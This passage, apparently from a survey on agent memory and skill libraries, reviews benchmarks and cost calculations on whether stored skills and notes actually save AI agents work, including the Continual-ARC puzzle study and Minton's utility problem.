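Other entries do no harm but aren't needed. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (Guo, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 240 logic and medical-calculation questions, with and without a relevant skill. The model answered 227 correctly with the skill, and 204 of those correctly without it too. It answered another seven correctly only without the skill.

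They used these pairs to decide when to load a skill on 160 new questions. Their system loaded one for 26.3% of the questions and answered 91.3% correctly. A model that judged whether to use the skill got the same score but loaded it for 98.8%. So the 39% in the invented calculation is probably too high, since it counts returns on which the agent would have done as well alone.

### When more tools and skills arrive

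Libraries can grow quickly. Liu and colleagues cite a count of public skills that rose from 2,179 to 40,285 in under three weeks in early 2026, and Zhou and colleagues list one platform with more than 700,000 skills.

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents lose abilities they already had as they are given more tools, skills or specialist agents. The benchmark adds these in stages, starting with those that tasks need most often, and retests agents on the earlier tasks at each stage. Everything those tasks need stays available, and the model doesn't change.

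In the worst cases, performance on earlier tasks fell by 5.3% with more tools, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more specialist agents. These are relative changes, and a chart caption in the same paper gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%. The specialists work under a lead agent that assigns them tasks. Performance fell mostly because the lead agent stopped calling specialists it needed, and less because it called irrelevant new ones. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with skills, as agents more often left them unopened than confused them with one another.

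A larger collection isn't always harmful. On a set of office tasks, agents solved 30.2% with the full collection of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task required, though they used nearly three times as many tokens with the full collection. The average success rate on these tasks stayed at 18.9% when skills were added. This is weak evidence that large skill libraries are safe, because the systems built on GPT-5 used almost none of the skills available, so extra ones had little chance to interfere.

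### Merging and retiring entries

An agent that writes a new entry after every run will soon have several for the same job. The shop's library might contain "march-refunds", "refund-report" and "monthly-refund-total". If a search returns all three, they leave less room for other useful entries. Correcting a mistake in one also leaves it in the others.

To prevent this, MemCryst compares each new skill with the existing ones before adding it. It describes each skill by its action, its target, how the target can be used and what the skill produces. If all four match an existing skill, it revises that one. Across 600 household tasks, the library stopped growing at five skills, which the system then kept revising. Revision raised success by only 1.2 points compared with leaving the skills as first written.

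*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) cleans up an existing skill library, using fixed rules to merge duplicates, repair faulty skills and retire those that agents rarely use successfully. In the paper's tests, this raised success by 0.7 to 2.9 points for agents that search the library. Even this modest gain may overstate the benefit, because the larger test libraries contained copies of skills deliberately damaged with the kinds of fault the rules look for.

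Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a maintenance program that archives unused skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, agents that save a skill after every new problem end up with "dozens of narrow near-duplicates". By default, the curator runs about once a week when the agent is idle. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, although an older passage on the same page gives 30 and 90 days. A skill the agent uses every day may also need retiring if a website it relies on has changed, but "stale" here refers only to lack of use.

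The curator never deletes skills automatically, and users can restore archived ones. A log records each change so that users can undo it. Merging similar skills is off by default because it typically takes 50 to 100 calls to a language model and can change much of the library. The curator saves a backup before it merges anything.

These defaults could be a problem for the refund report. If the owner asks for it on 1 May and again on 1 June, 31 days pass between uses, and the curator could archive the skill just before the agent needs it. The owner can prevent this by pinning the skill or naming it in a scheduled job. The curator also leaves alone any skill that the user asked the agent to write, unless the user hands it over to the curator.

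### Signs of failure in the logs

To find out where a library is losing its benefit, the harness needs to record which entries were in the library, which ones it showed the agent, which ones the agent opened and what the agent then did. The log can reveal three kinds of failure:

- **The entry is in the library, but the agent never sees it.** The router may have passed it over, or the curator may have archived it. The builder can search for the entry by hand using the original request. If it doesn't come up, the description or the search method needs work.
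- **The agent sees the entry but ignores it.** In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, opened only one and failed. Showing fewer entries is more likely to help than another reminder in the prompt.
- **The agent follows the wrong entry.** In *Representation Affects Retrieval* (2026), an agent that should have used a skill for analysing adverts used a general video skill instead. The harness always loaded the general skill's full text, and renaming that skill didn't help. In an example from Assay, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit a small countertop. Rules for other jobs, including one about checking music playback, distracted it from the size limit, and it succeeded once Assay hid them.

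## Designing a fair test of whether stored experience saves work

A log can show that the agent opened the refund procedure in May and finished in 14 steps, but not how many steps that run would have taken without the procedure. The 24 steps the agent took in March are a poor estimate, since there may have been fewer refunds in May, or the owner may have worded the request more clearly.

### The wiped copy

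A better comparison is with a wiped copy of the agent, which has its stored entries erased before each task. Both versions use the same model, tools and step limit and get the same tasks in the same order, so the library is the only deliberate difference. For the refund report, the builder would run the May request once with the library and once without it, starting from the same state of the site. Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles, uses this comparison.

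Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on a task as the agent's score with memory minus its score without. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, they divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (mean score with memory − mean score without) / (highest possible score − mean score without).

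If the wiped copy averages 0.6 out of 1 and the agent with memory averages 0.7, the gain is 25% of the available room. A high gain doesn't mean the agent is good, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2% over its wiped copy, but closed only 3.5% of the gap between GPT-5.4's score without memory and a perfect score. A test should therefore report the scores as well as the gain.

One of the benchmark's six tasks measures saved work directly. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score is the share of allowed queries it doesn't use. The top-ranked system's gain on this task came more from the copy with its memory wiped often scoring zero than from steady improvement with memory.

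The test tasks must also differ from the ones that filled the library, so the agent can't copy an old answer. For the refund report, a different month is enough. The test runs shouldn't add entries to the library. In a study of simulated trading, Lin and colleagues freeze a copy of the stored text after each update and test it on market episodes that the agent never learns from.

Agents also vary from one run to the next. Lin and colleagues tested agents early in a series and again after three unrelated episodes. An agent that stored nothing still did worse the second time in 23.6% of cases. A builder who ran each test once could mistake such a drop for damage done by new entries. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times per task, in varying orders, and still got wide margins. With its full history, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1%, plus or minus 9.1 points. The refund report only reads data,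 so the owner could safely run it five times with the library and five times without.

### A simpler memory for comparison

The test needs to compare the agent with a copy whose memory has been wiped and with a copy that keeps its raw records without distilling them into procedures. Beating the wiped copy shows only that remembering something helps. The second comparison is needed to show whether the procedures were worth writing, because the agent might have done as well with its raw records.

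Whether a memory system appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. *SCLATE* (2026) tests ten models in two harnesses with various memory systems. Every version with memory scored higher than the version without it. But adding another memory system to the harness's built-in memory led to a lower score than the built-in memory alone in 11 of 50 cases.

Asawa and colleagues included a very simple memory, which keeps the whole conversation history in the prompt until it no longer fits. The notepad lets the model keep its own notes. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and compacts it. The table shows the normalized gain with its 95% margin and the average cost of a full run through a task.

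| Model | Memory | Gain over wiped copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

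Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems holds for ACE but not for Mem0. ACE cost over three times as much as GPT-5.4's full history for less than half the gain, while Mem0 matched full history on both gain and cost. The table doesn't list separate costs for the wiped copies, so it doesn't show whether any of these memories made the work cheaper.

Full history is also easier to use in a benchmark of a few dozen tasks than in a shop that runs an agent all year. A longer test requires selecting from the raw records, and *Useful memories become faulty* recommends curated raw evidence over "an unfiltered firehose". For the refund report, the March trace would be enough.

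### Choosing the tasks and their order

Memory can't save much work when tasks have nothing in common, and it can hardly fail to when they are near-copies. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built series of tasks in which solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. They compared these with ordinary series, which don't guarantee any reuse, across coding, research and language reasoning. The specially built series separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary series, which barely separated them. On the ordinary series and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm.

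A specially built series of tasks shows whether a memory design can reuse anything at all, while results on an ordinary series are closer to what a user would gain. Comparing raw scores between the two doesn't measure the value of reuse. In Shu and colleagues' benchmark, the best listed accuracy on one set of coding tasks is 66.7% for the specially built series and 44.5% for the ordinary one. The list has no scores for agents without memory, so the 22-point difference could come from easier tasks in the specially built series.

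*Continual Learning Bench* is designed to favour memory. Asawa and colleagues accept a task only if its parts share a hidden structure that the model couldn't already know and that early parts help to reveal. In one task, an agent receives 90 radio scans and has to report every transmitter in the band, including those currently silent. A copy of the agent with its memory wiped can't know about the silent ones. A best gain of 25.4% is rather low for tasks like these.

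The order of tasks also affects how useful memory appears. The benchmark's tasks come in blocks, and conditions change between blocks. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first item of each new block separately from the gain within blocks. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, had almost no gain on the first items. Their memory helped mainly when items of the same kind came in a row. A test with twelve refund reports in a row would make such a system look good, but the owner's requests arrive a month apart, with other jobs in between.

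*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) accounts for task order by repeating a code-repair test in 27 random orders, using the same orders for each version of the agent. Agents with a separate memory for each family of tasks scored 0.063 higher than agents with one shared memory, and 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory. The shared memory was slightly worse on average than no updates, even though the same kind of lessons helped when the agent saw them only on related tasks.

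A single final score can hide losses on old tasks. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), the GEPA method rewrote one prompt that the agent used for every group of tasks. On average, it gained 6.2 points on the group it was learning from and lost 4.3 in stability across the others. Another method looked stable in two of the four series, but mostly because it had rejected at least half of its proposed updates. Retesting old tasks at intervals would reveal both problems.

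### Switching off the stored text

Even when an agent improves after learning, the stored text may not be the cause. Lin and colleagues test this by blocking the agent's access to the stored text after its learning episodes and repeating the held-out tests. They also run an agent that never learned. The table shows results for four of their methods, in the study's own score units.

| Method | Gain over non-learning agent, familiar conditions | Gain, changed conditions | Loss when the text is switched off |
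|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 | 0.450 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 |

SkillBoost and Trace2Skill lost much of their advantage without their text, as expected if the text caused that advantage. Switching off SkillOpt's skill made almost no difference overall.

These columns aren't quite comparable, because the last one appears to cover familiar and changed conditions together. But SkillOpt's two gains still average about 0.25, and its text accounts for none of that. The gain must come from another difference between the two agents, such as the surrounding instructions, or from chance. The main results have no margins of error, so it's hard to tell which.

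If an agent's only memory is a folder of skills, switching off the text and wiping the copy are the same test. They differ when the memory system also changes how the agent works, for example by adding an instruction to plan before acting. Wiping the copy then measures the effect of the whole memory system, while switching off the text measures the effect of the entries.

The study also shows why a test should look at the worst cases and measure how far performance falls, as well as how often. With SkillOpt, performance fell after unrelated learning in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than for the agent that learned nothing. But when performance fell, the average drop was 5.6 with SkillOpt, compared with 3.1 for the non-learning agent. Lin and colleagues also reversed some of the market patterns that agents had learned, and found no method that reliably adapted better than the non-learning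 agent.

### How an average can hide an improvement

Suppose that an agent without memory solves five easy tasks in 10 steps each and fails five hard ones. With memory, it solves the easy tasks in 8 steps each and also solves the hard ones in 30. Its mean number of steps per solved task has gone from 10 to

(5 × 8 + 5 × 30) / 10 = 19.

With the memory, the average work per solved task nearly doubled, although no task got slower. The average rose because it now includes hard tasks that the agent previously failed.

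Comparing only the tasks that both versions solved avoids this and gives the correct drop from 10 steps to 8, but it leaves out the five extra tasks solved with memory. To include them, the builder can divide all the steps, including those in failed runs, by the number of tasks solved. If the agent without memory gave up on each hard task after 40 steps, it used 250 steps to solve five tasks, or 50 per solved task. With memory, it used 190 steps to solve ten, or 19 per solved task.

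The number of steps per solution depends on when the agent gives up. If failed runs had been stopped after 20 steps, the version without memory would have used 30 steps per solution instead of 50. It makes sense to also report the success rate and the steps used on tasks that both versions solved. A call to a skill counts as one step however much work it does, so the builder should also record tokens, money and time.

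### When the refund skill pays for itself

Suppose each step of the invented refund report costs $0.02. Without the skill, the 24-step run costs $0.48. The skill cuts the run to three steps, which cost $0.06, plus $0.02 to read the skill, so each use saves $0.40. If the skill cost $1.20 to write and test, it pays for itself on the third use.

Now suppose the skill sometimes fails. The agent reads it, wastes 12 steps trying to use it and then does the job in the usual 24. Each failure costs $0.02 + $0.24 = $0.26 more than having no skill. If W is the cost of writing and testing, S the saving when the skill works, L the loss when it fails and p the share of uses that fail, the number of uses needed is

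W / ((1 − p) × S − p × L).

| Share of uses that fail | Average saving per use | Pays for itself on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.40 | 3rd use |
| 20% | $0.268 | 5th use |
| 40% | $0.136 | 9th use |
| 60% | $0.004 | 300th use |

At a 60% failure rate, a monthly report would take 25 years to recover $1.20. The average saving falls to zero at p = S / (S + L) = 0.40 / 0.66, or about 61%, so a skill that fails more often than that never recovers its cost. This calculation holds only if the agent notices when the skill has failed. If the agent misses the failure and reports a wrong total, the run costs only $0.08 and would look like a saving until the accountant checked the total.

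The answer also depends on what the skill is compared with. An agent with only a one-line note that refunds are under Orders would skip the 10 wrong turns and finish in 14 steps, for $0.30 including the cost of reading the note. Compared with the note, the skill saves $0.22 per use and pays for itself on the sixth use instead of the third.

Writing an entry can take only a small share of the extra tokens used for learning. In Lin and colleagues' study, SkillOpt used 36.3 million more tokens than the non-learning agent, but only 2.8 million of these were for writing and revising the skill. The rest were for running tasks and checking changes. SkillBoost, which improved most, used 86.8 million extra tokens. None of the nine methods used fewer tokens than the non-learning agent, although five learning episodes left little time for later savings to offset the extra tokens.

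A running total of tokens and time shows when that happens. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) includes one for a Codex plugin that lets the agent write tools and keep them for later tasks. The plugin was ahead from the second task, and after five tasks it had saved 110,351 tokens and 23 seconds. This single reported series shows that quick savings are possible, but not how common they are.

### Minton's utility problem

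Researchers met the same problem in planning programs in the 1980s. PRODIGY, a planner similar to STRIPS, learned control rules from its own searches, such as when to reject an action that would lead to a dead end. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that such rules may be correct and still not be useful. His measure was

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost.

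The matching cost is the time the program spends checking whether a rule applies, including when it doesn't. Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, but applies only once in 50 checks. It then saves an average of 2 milliseconds per check, so if each check takes 3 milliseconds, the rule makes the program slower.

Minton had PRODIGY estimate these quantities as it worked and discard rules that took more time to use than they saved. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) describes the experiments in Minton's book, which used several hundred problems in block stacking, robot planning and job scheduling. PRODIGY first learned from selected problems, then went through a settling period in which it dropped poor rules, and finally worked on test problems that got gradually harder. It typically kept about 20% of its rules. With those it ran two to three times as fast as without learning,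 close to its speed with hand-written rules.

Discarding rules and rewriting them to be quicker to check were both essential to this result. Minton also found that the order and choice of training problems affected what PRODIGY learned, so he arranged them from easy to hard. Zito-Wolf wished for a test of how much this mattered, since a program in ordinary use can't choose its problems. He also notes that some of the savings from good rules could be credited to useless ones, distorting the estimates. MemCryst's skill ratings have the same weakness.

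Other planners had similar trouble. *COMPOSER*, which presents a later learning system, cites four further studies in which learning made planning worse. Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, explain how this can happen even when every rule is sound. A planner with control rules checks all of them at every state it visits. If C is the number of states it would visit without rules, C′ the number with rules, R the cost of handling a state and M the cost of checking all the rules once, learning slows the planner when

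C′ × M > (C − C′) × R.

Suppose a planner's stored rules cut a search from 1,000 states to 200, and each state takes one unit of time to handle. The rules save 800 units, but the planner now has to check them 200 times. If a full check takes more than four units, the planner would be faster without the rules. The saving is limited because no rule can shorten the search below the length of the solution, but the time per check keeps growing if the planner keeps adding rules.

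Case-based reasoning is less vulnerable to this because the program looks up an old case once per problem. In the same example, the lookup could take up to 800 units before it cancelled the saving.

An agent's library adds work of its own. A router searches it once per run, but the model processes a list of skill descriptions again at every step, much as PRODIGY rechecked its rules.

Minton's formula can therefore change the conclusion about the refund skill. Suppose the shop's agent does 100 jobs a month, and only one is the refund report. The skill saves $0.40 on that report, which averages 0.4 cents per job. Its 100-token description is in the prompt for every job, and at 20 model calls per job, that adds 2,000 tokens. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, this costs 0.2 cents per job, or half the saving. The skill would then need six months to recover its $1.20 cost, even if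 it never failed.

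## What happened when the same tasks came back

Few benchmarks repeat a task with new details. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does this with grid puzzles, and compares agents with copies whose memory has been erased. When the agents decided what to store, most of them saved no measurable amount of work. Studies of web tasks, office work and a board game had more mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

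### A stream of returning puzzles

The puzzles come from ARC, a family of tests in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, and the solver has to work out the rule from examples. One rule draws diagonal lines from each coloured square. Lenton and colleagues chose 25 rules from the easiest edition, ARC-AGI-1, and used a generator to make eight new puzzles for each, 200 in all. As with a new month's refund report, the solver can reuse the rule from an earlier puzzle of the same kind but not its answer.

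At most four rules are active at a time. The agent typically encounters a rule in a burst of about three puzzles, then works on puzzles with other rules until the first one returns. The median gap between two puzzles with the same rule is 5 puzzles, and the longest is 141.

Each puzzle starts a new conversation. The agent sees the input grid and a label for the rule, but no examples. It can ask for an example or submit an answer, up to eight times each, and after each answer it learns only whether that answer was right. The agent is told in its instructions that rules come back with new grids and that both examples and wrong answers count against it.

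### The charge and the two measures

Each example costs 1 and so does each wrong answer. A puzzle that the agent fails to solve costs the full budget of 16, however few examples it asked for. For a solved puzzle, the percentage of the budget used is

u = 100 × (wrong answers + examples) / 16,

and for an unsolved one it is 100. Suppose the agent meets a new rule, asks for three examples, gives one wrong answer and then the right one. The charge is 4, or 25% of the budget. If it saves a program for the rule and that program solves the next puzzle at the first attempt, the second charge is zero.

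The share learned measures how much of the possible saving the agent achieved over the 200 puzzles:

L = (U_wiped − U_memory) / (U_wiped − U_perfect).

Each U is an average of u. An agent with perfect memory would use as much of the budget as the wiped copy the first time it meets each rule, and none after that. As an invented example, suppose the wiped copy uses 40% of the budget on every puzzle. One puzzle in eight introduces a new rule, so an agent with perfect memory would average 5%. If an agent with memory averages 26%, its share learned is (40 − 26) / (40 − 5) = 0.40.

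After the last puzzle, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent's memory and gave it two tests of 100 puzzles. One has four new puzzles for each of the 25 familiar rules. The other has 100 unseen rules, with one puzzle each. Here they report the share saved,

S = (U_wiped − U_memory) / U_wiped.

The charge doesn't include tokens, time or money, which Lenton and colleagues recorded but did not score. A share saved of 0.4 therefore means 40% less feedback, and the savings in tokens, time or money may be different.

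### Savings on familiar puzzles

Most of the experiments used two open models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the more capable GLM-5.3 Flash. The simplest memory is a cache that keeps the examples the agent has already obtained and shows them again without it having to get them again. With a program library, the model writes a Python program for each rule. The library keeps the program if it reproduces all the examples seen so far, and runs it first when the rule returns.

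The other methods use prime-agent, a general harness in which the agent can save notes, functions and skills. Lenton and colleagues tried it with its default prompts, then with a request after every puzzle to save anything that might help, and then with "expert guidance". The guidance describes the program library's method, which is to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it in a folder and run it when the rule comes back. The table shows shares saved, and its last row is for a copy of Qwen whose weights they trained.

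| Method | Qwen, familiar rules | GLM, familiar rules | Qwen, unseen rules | GLM, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of examples | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Library of tested programs | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| prime-agent, default prompts | −0.01 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| prime-agent, asked to save | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| prime-agent, expert guidance | 0.03 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
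| Trained weights | 0.57 | – | 0.29 | – |

GLM's figures with default prompts combine three complete runs. The first run alone would not have shown the effect, because its saving of 0.12 on familiar rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

The guidance made the largest difference for an agent that keeps files. In the second half of the stream, when GLM had already met every rule, 23% of the puzzles it solved with default prompts took no new work, compared with 74% with guidance. The copy whose files were wiped received the same guidance, so the saving came from the stored files rather than better instructions.

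An agent can have a low share saved and still use little of its budget. In the first run, GLM in prime-agent used 19.2% of the budget on familiar rules, slightly less than the 21.7% it used with the cache of examples. Its share saved was lower in prime-agent because its wiped copy used only 21.8%, compared with 39.0% for the model working without a harness. Both prime-agent and the program library let the model write a rule as code and test it before answering. With checking but nothing kept between puzzles, GLM used 19.2% of the budget, half of what it used alone. Keeping the programs reduced this to 3.7%.

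Lenton and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses: prime-agent, Hermes Agent and another open-source system called OpenClaw. The table shows the shares saved on familiar rules with the model at its high reasoning setting.

| Harness | Default prompts | Asked to save | Expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Hermes Agent | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
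| OpenClaw | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

With default prompts, no harness saved a measurable amount of work at any of the three reasoning settings. At the high setting, the cache of examples saved 0.51 and the program library 0.73. Among the harnesses that Lenton and colleagues merely asked to store their solutions, only prime-agent showed a gain clearly beyond chance.

### What was in the stored files

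The stored files show that each harness failed for a different reason.

GLM saved 106 useful notes in prime-agent, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types. But the harness showed at most six notes at the start of a puzzle, and chose them before it revealed which rule the puzzle used. On 154 of the 175 returns, the rule already had a note, but the harness showed that note only 40 times. The agent could have searched for the note the other times, but it searched or read its store on only 43 of the 154 returns.

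On the 40 returns where the right note appeared, GLM bought an average of 0.88 examples, used 10.6% of the budget and solved every puzzle. On the other 114, it bought 2.11 examples, used 23.7% of the budget and solved 108. The wiped copy used 24.7% on its returns, so having stored notes made little difference to budget use when the right one didn't appear. The 40 weren't a random sample and may have been easier puzzles, but the difference is large.

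GPT-6 Luna had a more basic problem in prime-agent, where it never saved notes for later sessions. Notes disappear when a session ends unless the agent marks them as global. The instructions explain this, but Luna never marked one as global in 600 sessions, so each new puzzle began with an empty store.

Hermes Agent did keep its skills, and the model loaded at least one nearly every time a task came back. But the skills mostly held general advice on approaching puzzles, which didn't save work on the repeat attempts. At the low reasoning setting, the agent also saved 41 files named after particular rules. It retrieved something naming the current rule on 46 repeat attempts, yet solved only 52% of those, compared with 81% of the rest. Those rules may have been the hardest, so the files didn't necessarily cause the lower solve rate.

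OpenClaw has a scheduled process that moves memories into a file the agent reads in every later session. It moves a memory only after the agent has searched for it several times, in at least three different ways. The agent seldom searched, so the process never moved anything. Even when Lenton and colleagues asked the agent to save notes, it wrote them but rarely read them. At the high setting, it left 50 notes named after particular rules and read the matching one on 1 of the 131 returns in its log. The guidance worked better because it also told the agent where to look.

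The harness setup may explain some of this. The researchers had not configured OpenClaw's memory search in the default runs, although a shorter test with the search working gave similar results. In prime-agent, a tool for reviewing and updating notes failed to load. When the researchers repeated two sets of GLM's runs with that tool installed, the agent used slightly less of the budget both times (13.0% against 15.4%, and 15.8% against 17.5%), but chance could explain both differences.

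### Giving a weak model good notes

Qwen's poor results could mean that it wrote bad notes or that it couldn't use good ones. To find out which, Lenton and colleagues gave Qwen notes that GLM had written while playing the stream. With GLM's ordinary notes, Qwen saved only 0.06 on familiar rules. When GLM had the expert guidance and left a tested program for every rule, Qwen still saved only 0.01. When Qwen had the guidance too, it saved 0.34.

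Even with the guidance, Qwen still opened the current rule's program in only 30 of the last 50 puzzles in the stream. The program gave the right answer in 27 of those 30, but Qwen solved only 17 of them. In two cases, it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied wrongly.

Lenton and colleagues then put all 71 of GLM's saved files into Qwen's prompt, about 89,000 tokens of text. The saving on familiar rules rose to 0.64, about as much as training the weights achieved. So Qwen could use the stored material when it didn't have to find it first. But every request had to include all that text, and there was still no measurable saving on unseen rules.

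### Unseen puzzles and trained weights

The program library saved almost nothing on unseen rules, which makes sense because a program for one rule can't solve a different one. Notes might have done better by recording methods that apply to many puzzles, but the paper's main text reports no measurable saving from any harness. An appendix with many more test runs puts GLM's saving with default prompts at 0.08, which is small but probably real.

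The generator builds all its rules from a shared set of basic functions, such as filling squares and moving objects, so an agent that stored these functions could in principle reuse them on new puzzles. Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to keep such a library, and the library ended up with 75 functions. Most of GLM's programs called a single function that held the whole solution, and only one function appeared in two programs. They then gave GLM 131 of the generator's own functions. It used them in fewer than a tenth of the unseen puzzles, and saved nothing. A library can help only so much here, because the agent has to buy examples to find out what a new rule is.

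The gains from training Qwen's weights did carry over to unseen rules. For every situation Qwen met during the stream, GLM read a page of advice on how to play and wrote the reply it would have given. The researchers then trained Qwen to imitate those 21,047 replies without showing it the page. On unseen rules, the trained model saved 0.29 and solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles in each round of testing, while the untrained model solved 13 to 26.

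Part of this improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen often failed to write an action that the harness could read, and on unseen rules it did worse in prime-agent than in a plain loop without tools. The plain loop used about 73% of the budget and the trained model used 60%, a saving of roughly 0.17. Showing the untrained model the page of advice also saved 0.09. But the trained model did clearly better than both, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

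More variety increased the saving on unseen rules, which rose to 0.40 when the agent served two users at once, each with 25 rules of their own. With four users it was 0.39, although longer training on their data raised it to 0.46.

A program library was still the better choice for familiar rules. Qwen used 22.4% of the budget with the library and 36.0% with trained weights. Training for one user took 263 hours of GPU time, which Lenton and colleagues price at $1,182, plus $71 for GLM's replies. It also needed a stronger model whose reasoning they could copy. Two other training methods they tried didn't work reliably.

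### How far the puzzle results extend

Lenton and colleagues call their reliance on fairly small models and the easiest set of puzzles a weakness, and leave open how well harnesses learn in other domains. Nearly all the results also come from one sequence of puzzles. The team replayed it with GLM under twelve other settings, such as longer gaps and different limits on examples. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the default harness saved between 0.12 and 0.38 on familiar rules. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though none of the three harnesses is its own.

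Early results on the harder editions look similar. On ARC-AGI-2, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro saved 0.92 on familiar rules with a program library and 0.66 with expert guidance, but nothing measurable with default prompts. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. Kimi solved 65.8% of the levels in the prime-agent harness, whether or not it could keep its notes, and 25.8% without the harness. The improvement came from the harness's tools, but someone who compared only those two figures could easily credit its memory.

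The puzzles are easier than office work in one way, because each comes with a label that identifies its rule exactly. The shop owner's requests have no such label, so if the owner asks for "refund totals" one month and "what we paid back in April" the next, the agent has to recognize that both need the same entry.

### The same web tasks five times over

*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (Bi, Hu and Nasir, 2025) reports savings on tasks that came back unchanged. The experiments used REAL, a benchmark of 112 everyday tasks on copies of 11 well-known websites, and ran every task five times with each of five models. The copies always behave the same way, so a click that worked once will work again.

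The PRAXIS memory stores single actions rather than whole procedures. Each entry records the agent's goal, the action it took, and how the page looked before and after. At each step, the system finds the entries whose pages most resemble the current one, puts those with the most similar goals first, and shows them to the agent. In the refund report, an agent looking at the order list would see what it had clicked there in March.

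| Model | Steps without memory | Steps with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 27.7 | 20.8 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.9 | 22.3 | 23% |
| Llama 4 | 19.8 | 16.2 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 24.2 | 20.7 | 14% |

The average number of steps fell from 25.2 to 20.2, and every model improved. The share of runs that succeeded rose from 40.3% to 44.1%. Bi and colleagues also measured reliability, the success rate on tasks the agent solved at least once in five attempts. It rose from 74.5% to 79.0%, while the share of tasks solved at least once rose only from 53.7% to 55.7%. So more than half of the improvement in success rate came from repeating earlier successes more consistently, and the rest from solving additional tasks.

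This is weaker evidence than the puzzle study. The step counts include only tasks the agent solved at least once, and those tasks can differ between the two versions. Bi and colleagues report no margins of error or token counts, although every step with memory also requires a search and a longer prompt. They also don't report whether the fifth attempt was better than the first, which would show the agent learning as it went. All three authors work for Altrina, the company that makes the agent. Still, a drop of 14% to 25% in steps with five models is unlikely to be chance.

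### Stored skills against plain history

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on related tasks rather than repeated ones. It arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work) from easy to hard, so that the agent could use skills from earlier tasks in later ones. After each task, the agent saw feedback on its answer and could write or revise skills. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, its average score was higher than that of a copy that started every task afresh.

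The agent kept its earlier conversation as well as its skills, so either could have helped. To separate the two, Guan and colleagues ran a third version that kept the conversation and feedback but couldn't write skills. They tested it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare. The version that started afresh averaged 0.469 out of 1. The version with only its history averaged 0.585, and the version that also wrote skills did no better, at 0.582.

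The averages combine kinds of task that had different results. On questions with one exact answer, skills scored higher than plain history in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. Plain history scored higher in five of six comparisons on open-ended answers, which a model graded against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help when a procedure or output format is fixed, but can keep the agent using an old approach when the task calls for a new one. The refund report is the first kind of task.

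They measured the quality of answers, not steps or tokens, so the study can't show which version was cheaper.

### Practice at a board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported almost no learning from repetition. Agents played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based adventure game, 10 or 30 times in a row. They could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did no better at the end than at the beginning.

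In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, and a player making random moves loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and didn't improve with practice. They also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the best possible score. A strategy guide by an experienced player helped them complete 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, so the agents could make some use of good notes that they hadn't managed to write themselves.

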